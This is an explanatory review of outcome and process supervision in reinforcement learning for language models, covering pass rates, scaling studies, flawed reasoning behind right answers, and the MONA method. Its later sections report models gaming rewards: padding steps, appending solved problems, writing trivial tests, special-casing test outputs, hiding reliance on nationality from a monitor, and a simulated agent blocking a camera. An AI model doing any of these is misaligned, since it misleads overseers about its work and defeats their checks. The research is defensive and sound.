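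Training might also make a model more likely to recall test answers that it saw during pretraining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues for this explanation and identifies network layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it treats questions as leaked if the model's answers change from wrong to right during training, and the model could have learned to reason through some of them. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem combining several subjects worked better than larger data sets. Gains across so many subjects could come from better reasoning or from finishing answers better.

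### Why the starting pass rate matters

All these models could already solve some problems. When a model almost never succeeds, verdicts carry very little information, and extra attempts may teach it nothing. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives an example from models that solve puzzles by generating video. With a reward only for complete success, 1,000 updates raised the success rate on mazes from 66.1 to 72.9 per cent. On FlowFree, a harder puzzle, training raised the rate only from 2.4 to 2.5 per cent.

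A more detailed check of the result can help when full success is rare. *T1* (2026) trained an agent to carry out long tasks through a computer's command line. At first, many attempts met some of a task's requirements but received no reward. *T1* then rewarded the agent for the number of checks its finished work passed. This still grades only the result, so it needs no labels on steps, but someone has to write several informative checks for every task. *T1* notes that another collection of tasks, TMax-15k, had too few such checks.

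### New abilities or more reliable ones

If training works best where a model already succeeds, it may only make existing abilities more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

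For example, suppose the original model has a pass rate of 2 per cent on every problem. With 256 attempts at each, it solves 99 per cent of them at least once. If training raises the pass rate to 90 per cent on three-fifths of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest, average accuracy rises from 2 to 54 per cent, but the model can no longer solve more than 60 per cent of the problems, however many attempts it makes.

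Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model solved. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The original model could also have produced the trained model's solutions with reasonable probability. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made good solutions easier to sample without adding new ways of reasoning, whereas distillation from a stronger model could add them.

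Yue and colleagues drew their conclusion from the methods and models of early 2025. Most of the mathematics models had trained on GSM8K and MATH, which are fairly small and easy by current standards. The researchers suggested that longer training, better exploration, or tasks with many turns might give a different result.

On long tasks, it is also harder to distinguish a new ability from a more reliable one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that the chance of success falls exponentially with the length of a solution, so improving existing skills can put previously unsolvable problems within reach. If a model gets each of 100 steps right 90 per cent of the time, it succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the figure to 98 per cent, it succeeds about once in eight, so a user would see a practically impossible problem become manageable even though the model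 had learned no new step.

Failing to solve a problem in a fixed number of attempts is therefore weak evidence that a model can't solve it. Cheng and colleagues trained a model on problems that it had failed 128 times in a row, and found that more attempts per problem during training increased the share it could solve at least once in a few tries. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt would have an 88 per cent chance of failing 128 times in a row, but an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 2,048 attempts, the most that Cheng and colleagues used.

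Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 17,000 problems, which raised its score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. To find which individual token choices produced the gain, they had the original model write the solutions, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced about 4 per cent of the tokens and recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. Just making the original model begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35 per cent.

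The original model could evidently do most of the reasoning once something else made a few decisions for it. Those decisions had large effects because each one changed the text the model continued from, and solutions became almost twice as long. Making the original model favour its own most probable solutions did not consistently improve its AIME results. Training had therefore taught the model something about which choices to make, even if it had taught few new steps.

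The same experiment suggests that higher accuracy doesn't have to reduce variety. With 256 attempts per problem, the combined models solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 61.4 per cent for the trained model alone. But the combination runs both models for every token, so each attempt takes more computation.

Studies of models' internal activity give mixed evidence on whether this training adds new abilities. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined a 1-billion-weight model at 13 points during training on GSM8K. Simple classifiers could detect planted reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity about equally well throughout, scoring between 0.80 and 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features that had no measurable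 link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. The two papers use different measures, and neither directly tests whether a model can solve problems it could not solve before. Tests of behaviour are more informative, and mostly support the view that this training selects and strengthens abilities the model already has, sometimes enough to change what it can do in practice.

### Keeping the pass rate useful

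Engineers can choose problems that the model solves some of the time. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* compared problems of different difficulty with the same total number of attempts, and medium difficulty gave the best average results for all three models tested. Sorting problems by difficulty also uses attempts. Estimating the pass rates of 50,000 problems from 16 attempts each takes 800,000 attempts, 15 per cent of R1-Zero's total, and the estimates go out of date as the model improves.

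Selecting problems too narrowly can do harm. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model only on problems that it had never solved in 128 attempts, it lost much of its ability on easier ones. Replacing half the set with problems that it solved 30 to 60 per cent of the time largely prevented this, though the model did slightly worse on the hardest problems. Adding very easy problems did not help further.

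Making more attempts at each problem means that fewer problems have to be discarded. A problem with a pass rate of 1 per cent produces at least one success in only 15 per cent of groups of 16 attempts, but in 99 per cent of groups of 512. *BroRL* (2025) raised the number of attempts per problem to hundreds or thousands and reports that this used both data and computation more efficiently than an earlier method, partly because fewer groups had to be discarded. The gain also came partly from better use of the hardware, which nearly doubled how fast the model could generate attempts.

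A program can also write new problems and adjust their difficulty to the model. *RLVE* (2025) does this with 400 problem generators. A model with 1.5 billion weights did better on six reasoning tests after training on the generated problems than after the same number of updates on a fixed set of 103,000 mathematics problems. The method works only for problems that a program can generate and check.

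A reverse curriculum makes a hard problem easier by starting the model partway through a correct solution. In the fifty-step example, starting from the beginning gives a pass rate of 0.5 per cent, while starting after 40 correct steps gives 35 per cent. If the model practises the last ten steps until it gets each one right 98 per cent of the time, moving the start back by ten steps gives a pass rate of 28 per cent. If it reaches the same accuracy at each stage, the pass rate is still 16 per cent when it first attempts the whole problem. However, someone must supply a correct partial solution, so the method uses some of the step-level information that outcome supervision was meant to avoid.

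In a theoretical setting, a learner can get the same benefit from short problems without worked solutions. Rajaraman and colleagues start with a model that can solve problems of length *B* but almost never solves problems of a much greater length *T*. Their algorithm trains on short problems, checks only their final states, and joins the results to solve longer ones. The starting model then needs a reasonable pass rate only at length *B*, which can be exponentially easier to achieve than the same rate at length *T*. Like their result on labelled steps, this requires each intermediate state to contain all the information needed for the rest of the problem.

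Training on worked examples first can raise the pass rate before any rewards are involved. R1's developers did this with thousands of examples, but *DeepSeek-R1* says the purpose was mainly to make the reasoning pleasant to read. R1-Zero had already learned without worked examples, and it wrote the first drafts of many of those used for R1. R1 is therefore poor evidence that a strong model needs such preparation. Weaker models may depend on it more. Yue and colleagues note that researchers working on programming or images usually start from models already trained on instructions, because starting from a purely pretrained model is unstable and less effective.

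### Varying problems, attempts and computation separately

Scaling studies measure how results change as a run gets larger. In more than 400,000 GPU hours of experiments, Khatri and colleagues found that the pass rate *R* on new problems follows an S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid / *C*)^*B*).

*R*₀ is the pass rate at the start, *A* is the ceiling, and *C* is the amount of computation. *C*_mid is the amount of computation needed to reach half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU hours of the largest run closely predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000.

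The model and the set of problems stay fixed along each curve, so extra computation means more passes through the same problems. Most changes to the method, including the order of the problems, affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling more than they affected the ceiling itself. A few details did change the ceiling. For example, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, so what looks like a shortage of data can be a fault in the training.

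Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, varied the size of the model as well, from 0.5 to 72 billion weights. They fitted the error rate *L* with

log *L* = −*k* log *X* + *E*,

where *X* is the amount of data or computation, *k* measures how efficiently the model learns, and *E* is a constant for each model. If *k* were 0.1, ten times as much data would cut the error rate by about a fifth. Larger models had a higher *k*, although the improvement slowed beyond 32 billion weights. This formula has no ceiling, unlike that of Khatri and colleagues, but the two can look alike over the middle of a run, and neither is safe to extend far beyond the measurements.

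Tan and colleagues compared new problems with repeated ones by shrinking the problem set while keeping the total amount of training fixed. Using each problem up to 25 times was not significantly worse than using more problems fewer times, but at 100 repetitions the model overfitted. The single-problem experiment repeated its problem far more often without such damage, but it started from a model that was easy to improve, and its headline scores came from the best point in each run.

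These results suggest that when problems with checked answers are scarce, engineers could train the strongest available model on them first and then distill it into smaller ones, since larger models learn more from the same problems. The stronger model must also be a suitable teacher, which higher scores alone don't guarantee.

Cheng and colleagues come closest to varying everything separately. They write the total number of attempts as

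*C* = *B*_p × *n* × *M*,

where *B*_p is the number of problems in each update, *n* is the number of attempts at each problem, and *M* is the number of updates. As the total budget grew, the best *n* rose and then levelled off. For problems that the model initially solved 30 to 60 per cent of the time, it reached 512, far above the 16 in R1-Zero's training, and going up to 2,048 brought no further gain. The number of problems in each update mattered much less. Changing it moved the test results by 1.9 per cent, compared with 9.2 per cent for changing *n*.

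One reason for the high *n* is that an update that helps with one problem can undo progress on another. With only eight attempts per problem, the model ended training unable to solve some problems that it had often solved before. Larger groups of attempts spread the improvement more evenly across problems. On hard problems the best *n* was lower, because with very large groups most attempts went to problems that the model still never solved.

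The number of distinct problems limits how far extra attempts can help. With 6,000 problems, results kept improving up to 512 attempts per problem, but with 500 problems they were best at 256, and 512 led to overfitting. More problems may help agents even more. *CUA-Gym* (2026) trained a computer-use agent on 1,400, 3,000 or 12,000 tasks, with the same starting model and settings. More tasks gave better results throughout training, and the 12,000-task run showed no sign of levelling off.

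Such patterns may not hold for every kind of task. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted similar formulas to agents learning the video game Craftax. The individual fits were accurate, but the best results for a given amount of computation did not follow one simple law throughout training. The paper therefore argues against expecting a scaling law for arbitrary reinforcement learning tasks.

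## Correct answers from faulty reasoning, and rewards that can be gamed

The accuracy figures in the previous section measure only final answers. Outcome supervision gives full reward for a right answer even if the reasoning is invalid, so a model can learn unreliable ways of reaching answers. Grading the steps reduces this problem but creates another, because a model can learn to write steps that score well without solving the task. Researchers have found both faults in recent models. Which one is worse depends mainly on how well a program can check the result and how reliable the step grader is.

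### Answer errors and reasoning errors

Uesato and colleagues ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a language task, using GSM8K's grade-school math problems and a 70-billion-parameter language model. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among right answers, how often the written reasoning contained a mistake. To measure the second rate, people read solutions to 200 correctly answered problems from each version of the model.

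One version of the model learned from final answers. It started with five worked examples in its prompt and wrote 96 solutions to each training problem. The researchers trained it to imitate the solutions with right answers, then repeated the process. Another version learned to imitate the worked solutions in GSM8K. On new problems, each version wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

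| Training | Method of choosing | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answers only | outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Rewards from an outcome reward model | outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
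| Worked solutions, then rewards from an outcome reward model | outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Worked solutions, then rewards from a process reward model | process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on answers alone gave nearly the same answer accuracy as training on worked solutions, using one to four label tokens per question instead of hundreds. But the model's reasoning was faulty much more often. In one solution about face masks, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still multiplied the right numbers and got the correct answer, 12.

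Uesato and colleagues report a fall in reasoning error from 14.0 to 3.4 per cent, but the 14.0 per cent is the best earlier result, from a larger model called PaLM-540B, not the starting point of their own model. The 3.4 per cent came from a model that first imitated worked solutions and then learned from an outcome reward model, so it doesn't show that verdicts alone are enough. It also doesn't show that outcome reward models beat process reward models, since the gap between 3.4 and 3.8 per cent is less than one solution in 200. The human readers also disagreed considerably. If a mistake counts only when both readers saw it, the 19.8 per cent in the first row becomes 7.9 per cent, and if one reader is enough, it becomes 31.7 per cent.

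The low reasoning error with an outcome reward model is surprising because the model was trained only on whether final answers were correct. Its scores for individual steps agreed with human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model could learn to recognise a correct step more easily than to work out the answer. It therefore approximated a process reward model. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

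Sound reasoning also made it easier to tell which answers to trust. Withholding the 30 per cent of answers that a reward model scored lowest cut the error rate on the rest fivefold for the model trained on worked solutions, but only threefold for the one trained on final answers.

### How invalid steps reach a right answer

A model can reach the correct answer by guessing, especially when a problem has few possible answers. It can make two errors that cancel, such as dropping one minus sign and later another. Or it can use an invalid shortcut that happens to work, like crossing out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. *FAPO* (2025) describes models that guess answers or skip parts of the reasoning.

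Such successes matter most on hard problems. Suppose that an attempt has valid reasoning with probability *v*, and that an attempt with invalid reasoning still reaches the right answer with probability *g*. If valid reasoning always succeeds, the share of right answers with invalid reasoning is

(1 − *v*)*g* / (*v* + (1 − *v*)*g*).

If *g* is 5 per cent, faulty reasoning produces 0.6 per cent of the correct answers on problems that the model reasons through correctly nine times in ten, and 49 per cent on problems where it does so only one time in twenty. GRPO gives every success in a group the same credit, so on the harder problems about half of the rewarded attempts would reinforce invalid reasoning.

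*FAPO* found that correct answers reached through faulty reasoning persisted throughout training. They sped up progress early on, when the model rarely produced a fully correct solution. Once it did so more often, they may have held it back by reinforcing unreliable reasoning. Removing all of them from the start could therefore slow training.

### Measurements in recent models

The gap between correct answers and valid reasoning that Uesato and colleagues found on grade-school problems is much larger on olympiad mathematics. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), people graded solutions from models trained on outcomes, such as DeepSeek-R1. The final answer was right in 80.1 per cent of solutions but the reasoning was valid in only 39.7 per cent, so about half of the right answers lacked valid reasoning. Part of the increase may come from a stricter grading standard, because an olympiad solution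 has to justify more than a solution to a word problem does.

The more attempts a model gets at a problem, the more likely it is to reach the right answer at least once by luck. If it can never solve the problem properly but has a 5 per cent chance of hitting the answer on each attempt, it has a 96 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 64 attempts. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) measured the effect on AIME 2024 problems, using a 4-billion-weight Qwen model trained on outcomes. The share of problems with at least one right answer kept growing with the number of attempts, but the share with at least one properly reasoned solution was much lower and seemed to level off near 64 attempts.

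This bears on the dispute over whether outcome supervision adds new abilities. Yue and colleagues found that base models solve more problems than trained ones when both get many attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that the usual measure credits the base model with answers that probably came from poor reasoning. When both the answer and the reasoning had to be correct, the trained models did better at every number of attempts, and the improvement appeared early in training. Lucky answers can't fully explain the earlier result, since most of the base model's successes that Yue and colleagues checked by hand included a valid solution. Still, outcome supervision evidently can improve reasoning as well as answers, though it leaves many flawed solutions in place.

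Stronger models may also need fewer shortcuts. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier work that found a gap of about 16 percentage points between the rates of correct answers and correct reasoning, and other work that found the gap widened as models grew. In the paper's own tests, however, the gap shrank for the best and largest models.

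Using a model to check the reasoning helps less than one might hope. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) had recent models grade solutions from 0 to 3. When both the answer and the reasoning were wrong, they gave full marks at most 2.6 per cent of the time. When the answer was right but the reasoning was invalid, they gave full marks far more often:

| Grader | Full marks for a right answer with invalid reasoning |
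|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.3% |
| GPT 5 | 48.4% |
| o1 | 74.8% |

The correct final answers may have biased the graders, or the flaws in these solutions may have been harder to detect. Either way, a judge model is least reliable on the solutions that outcome supervision wrongly rewards. The best graders here miss far fewer flaws than o1 did, but they still accept about one in six of these solutions.

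### Whether the model uses its written steps

Even a valid solution may not describe how the model reached its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this by cutting the reasoning short after each token and making the model answer at once. Let *p*_k be the probability of its eventual answer after *k* tokens of reasoning, and *p*_T the probability after all *T*. Their measure of causal importance is

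CIR = (1/*T*) Σ JS(*p*_k, *p*_T),

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model is as sure of its answer before the reasoning as after it, CIR is zero and the written steps made no difference.

A second measure tests whether the reasoning is complete enough for someone else to use. Yu and colleagues deleted the answer from the text and asked another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out twice, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the two answers agree. The test is lenient because it doesn't require every necessary step.

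One study trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding it for correct final answers. The causal importance of the model's reasoning decreased on 19 of the tasks, and the reasoning's sufficiency decreased on 17. On a geometry task, the model learned to write out the line equations and intersections it used, which a reader could check. On a matrix task, its answers improved while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

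Where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer without any reasoning gave similar accuracy. The model evidently didn't need the steps for those tasks, so the reward didn't favor making them informative. Results should differ on harder problems that a small model can't solve without writing out steps, and the tasks with very large gains suggest that they do. On the other tasks, training first on a small number of good worked examples made the reasoning more informative. Adding the two measures to the reward did too, without reducing accuracy.

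### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

While developing R1, DeepSeek-AI tried rewarding each step, which seems a natural remedy for faulty reasoning, and gave it up. *DeepSeek-R1* lists three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because models may label steps poorly and people can't label enough of them. Third, a learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computing and complicates the training process.

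DeepSeek-AI found process reward models useful for ranking finished solutions or guiding a search, but thought the benefit in large-scale training too small to justify the extra computation. It gave no figures and said that its failure doesn't show the approach can't work. The first two reasons are somewhat weaker now, because general models have become much better at grading mathematical steps. The third applies to any learned reward. For that reason, in R1's final round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-AI used rewards from a model of human preferences for only the last 400 of 1,700 updates.

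### How models game step scores

*ScalePRM* (2025) trained a model on the overall verdict of a learned grader that read the whole response. The model learned to attempt the assigned problem and then append a different problem that was already solved. The grader gave these responses full marks even though the assigned problem remained unsolved. With two versions of the process reward model as grader, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 updates. An outcome reward model worked until about update 400 and then failed suddenly. Requiring exactly one answer, with nothing after it, blocks this particular trick.

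When *ScalePRM* based 40 per cent of the reward on the average step score, the number of steps rose steadily along with the reward. A model can raise this average by adding trivial steps, without fixing its mistakes. For example, a solution with three steps that score 0.9 and a crucial one that scores 0.3 has an average of 0.75. Adding six trivial steps that score 1.0 raises the average to 0.90.

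Other rewards encourage the opposite. If a solution's score is its lowest step score, or the product of all of them, each extra step can lower the score. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a 7-billion-weight Qwen model trained on step rewards eventually wrote only a single step. Reward models trained with and without step labels both led to gaming, but it appeared much later without the labels. The paper attributed the kind of gaming mainly to patterns in the labels, which suggests that better data can delay the problem.

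The usual warning sign that a model is gaming a step reward is that real success drops while the reward keeps rising. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports this in an agent whose reward model was trained on 10,000 attempts. Training several reward models on different parts of the data didn't help, because all their scores rose together. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model rewarded for matching human critiques began to repeat the same critique. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained an agent to edit videos and rewarded useful habits such as inspecting the footage. After about 30 updates, the agent still gathered evidence but often stopped before producing a final result.

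The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a sensible standard for such cases: a reward need not be perfect, but optimising it must improve the real task. A step grader can be accurate on ordinary solutions and still fail this standard, because training searches for the unusual solutions that the grader gets wrong.

### Tying step rewards to progress and results

One response is to reward each step for progress, measured as the change it makes in the chance of a right answer. A trivial step then earns nothing, and stopping early gives up whatever chance of success remained. As shown earlier, if these rewards are exact, a model can't raise their total without solving more problems. Learned estimates of progress are less safe. If each reward is the difference between two successive predictions and the last prediction is the checked result, errors in between cancel over the whole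 attempt. But a method that trains on each reward separately can still favor a step that merely looks promising. The agent in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* used its scores only to rank alternative responses, and its success rate still fell.

Another approach makes the reward for reasoning steps depend on the final result. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes Posterior-GRPO, a method for programming tasks that rewards reasoning only if the code runs successfully. On hard tasks, where almost every attempt fails, this removes most of the step rewards just when the pass-or-fail results carry the least information. A model could also still game the reasoning score on programs that succeed.

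The video-editing agent's developers instead reduced the weight of the step reward to zero between updates 20 and 30. The step reward still guided early training, but later training used the outcome alone, and this schedule reduced the gaming. It also led to longer reasoning and more frequent reflection than a fixed weight did.

Combined step and outcome rewards seem to balance the faults of each. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) trained small models on step rewards, outcome rewards or a mixture. Models trained only on step rewards often wrote long solutions whose steps looked plausible individually but contradicted each other. Those trained only on outcome rewards made more mistakes in derivations and arithmetic. The mixture produced the fewest catastrophic errors. GPT-4o classified the errors, so the comparison depends on how accurate its classifications were.

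### The safety case for supervising process

All these remedies need a trustworthy check of the final result. Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) of Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit, argued for supervising the process where no such check exists. The results of thirty-year forecasts or new government policies, for example, arrive too late to train a system on. But people often trust work before seeing its result. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted to build AI systems this way, by dividing long tasks into short ones that people can understand and judge separately.

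Their longer-term argument is about safety. Any measure of a distant result is a substitute for what people want, and it can't fully separate good results from results that only look good. A sufficiently capable system trained on that measure will eventually find unwanted ways to raise it, such as tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. If people instead choose each part of a system because they understand why it should work, there may be no such measure to game.

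Uesato and colleagues make a related argument about an assistant that talks to the same user many times. If its reward is the user's total satisfaction, it can gain by nudging the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people grade each action separately, a later change in preferences doesn't raise the reward for the action that caused it. Developers could try to penalise the nudging instead, but only where they can detect it.

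GSM8K can't test this argument, because a bad arithmetic step usually makes the answer worse, whereas manipulating a user may improve the measured result. In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, OpenAI hoped that supervising steps would be both more effective and better aligned with what people want, but acknowledged that nobody knew whether the results would extend beyond mathematics.

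The main practical objection to building systems from understandable parts is competition. Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that training a whole system on its final result can almost always improve any one measure, and that such systems had already displaced more structured ones in vision and language. They hoped that developers of systems built from understandable parts would reject changes that made the parts harder to understand. A commenter on the post doubted that developers would keep doing this under pressure to improve results, but thought modular systems had a better chance of competing on cost, since many products could share the same parts.

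### MONA

Step rewards alone don't give the protection that Uesato and colleagues describe. Ordinary reinforcement learning still adds up the rewards over an attempt, so a step can earn credit for making a later reward easier to get. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a way to remove that credit. They use the term "multi-step reward hacking" for cases where a system gets an undeserved reward through several steps, at least two of which are necessary.

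Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the step *a* that maximises

*r*(*s*, *a*) + *V*(next situation),

where *r* is the immediate reward and *V* is the expected reward from everything that follows. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, replaces the second term:

*r*(*s*, *a*) + approval(*s*, *a*).

The approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. The overseer may research the question at length or ask the system to explain itself, but must not use what happens afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under this rule, training gives the system no incentive to influence later situations or rewards. The system can still gain by making the present step look better than it is.

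Three experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received a reward for valid, correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, then code that passed them but failed a better set of hidden tests. Under MONA, it earned less measured reward but did better on the hidden tests.

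The second experiment used invented loan applications in which nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. Ordinary training produced near-perfect decisions, which should have been impossible without nationality, yet the monitor found almost no mention of it. Changing only the nationality in the applications made the model's performance collapse, which confirmed that its decisions depended on it. With MONA, accuracy stayed near 70 per cent and changing the nationality made no difference. Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can make that reasoning less informative to overseers.

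In the third experiment, a simulated agent on a grid was supposed to push one block into a hole, after which a camera would end the task. Agents trained to look many steps ahead blocked the camera and collected the reward twice, while an agent trained with MONA pushed in one block as intended. When the approval was less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to complete the task at all. Even when the approval was very noisy, looking some intermediate number of steps ahead gave good performance without the hack.

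MONA's protection depended on the source of the approval. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also had a fixed copy of the model finish the task and used its result as the approval. The model again learned to make nationality affect the decision. Labels from sampled continuations, and progress rewards based on them, would therefore lose MONA's protection. Tying step rewards to results makes the steps harder to game but restores the incentive to game the results. Which remedy is better depends on whether developers have more reason to trust the check on the result or the overseer's judgement.

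### What MONA costs and where it may fail

A system trained with MONA will usually score lower on the measured reward, because it doesn't maximise total reward. It also won't learn excellent plans that its overseer can't recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Go has a perfect measure of success, so the surprise was harmless, but when the measure is imperfect, a baffling plan may be brilliant or a hack. They think MONA is worth these drawbacks only for systems well beyond human ability and don't recommend it for current ones.

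MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote code that checked for each test and returned the expected output, although a penalty for long code discouraged this. Developers therefore have to make steps small enough to judge, and nobody knows how small that is for a very capable system. In a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add that each step of a harmful plan might look like the best option to people. A system might also follow such a plan even if training never rewarded it.

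A commenter on the post asked whether training on an overseer's opinion would just produce actions that impress the overseer but achieve little. Shah replied that a weak system would be more likely to click the wrong link occasionally, and that an overseer who could see the history would help it recover. This is plausible for simple computer tasks, but less reassuring for systems capable enough to mislead their overseers, which are the ones MONA is meant for.

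The same commenter asked why companies hadn't already adopted the method if it worked. The reply, from early 2025, was that serious reward hacking was still rare and that MONA often lowers the measured reward. The experiments don't show how large that reduction would be in practice, because both language-model tasks had only two steps and the researchers designed all three tasks to make hacking easy to observe. They had tried more realistic settings at the start of the project, but found it very hard to get even ordinary multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models.
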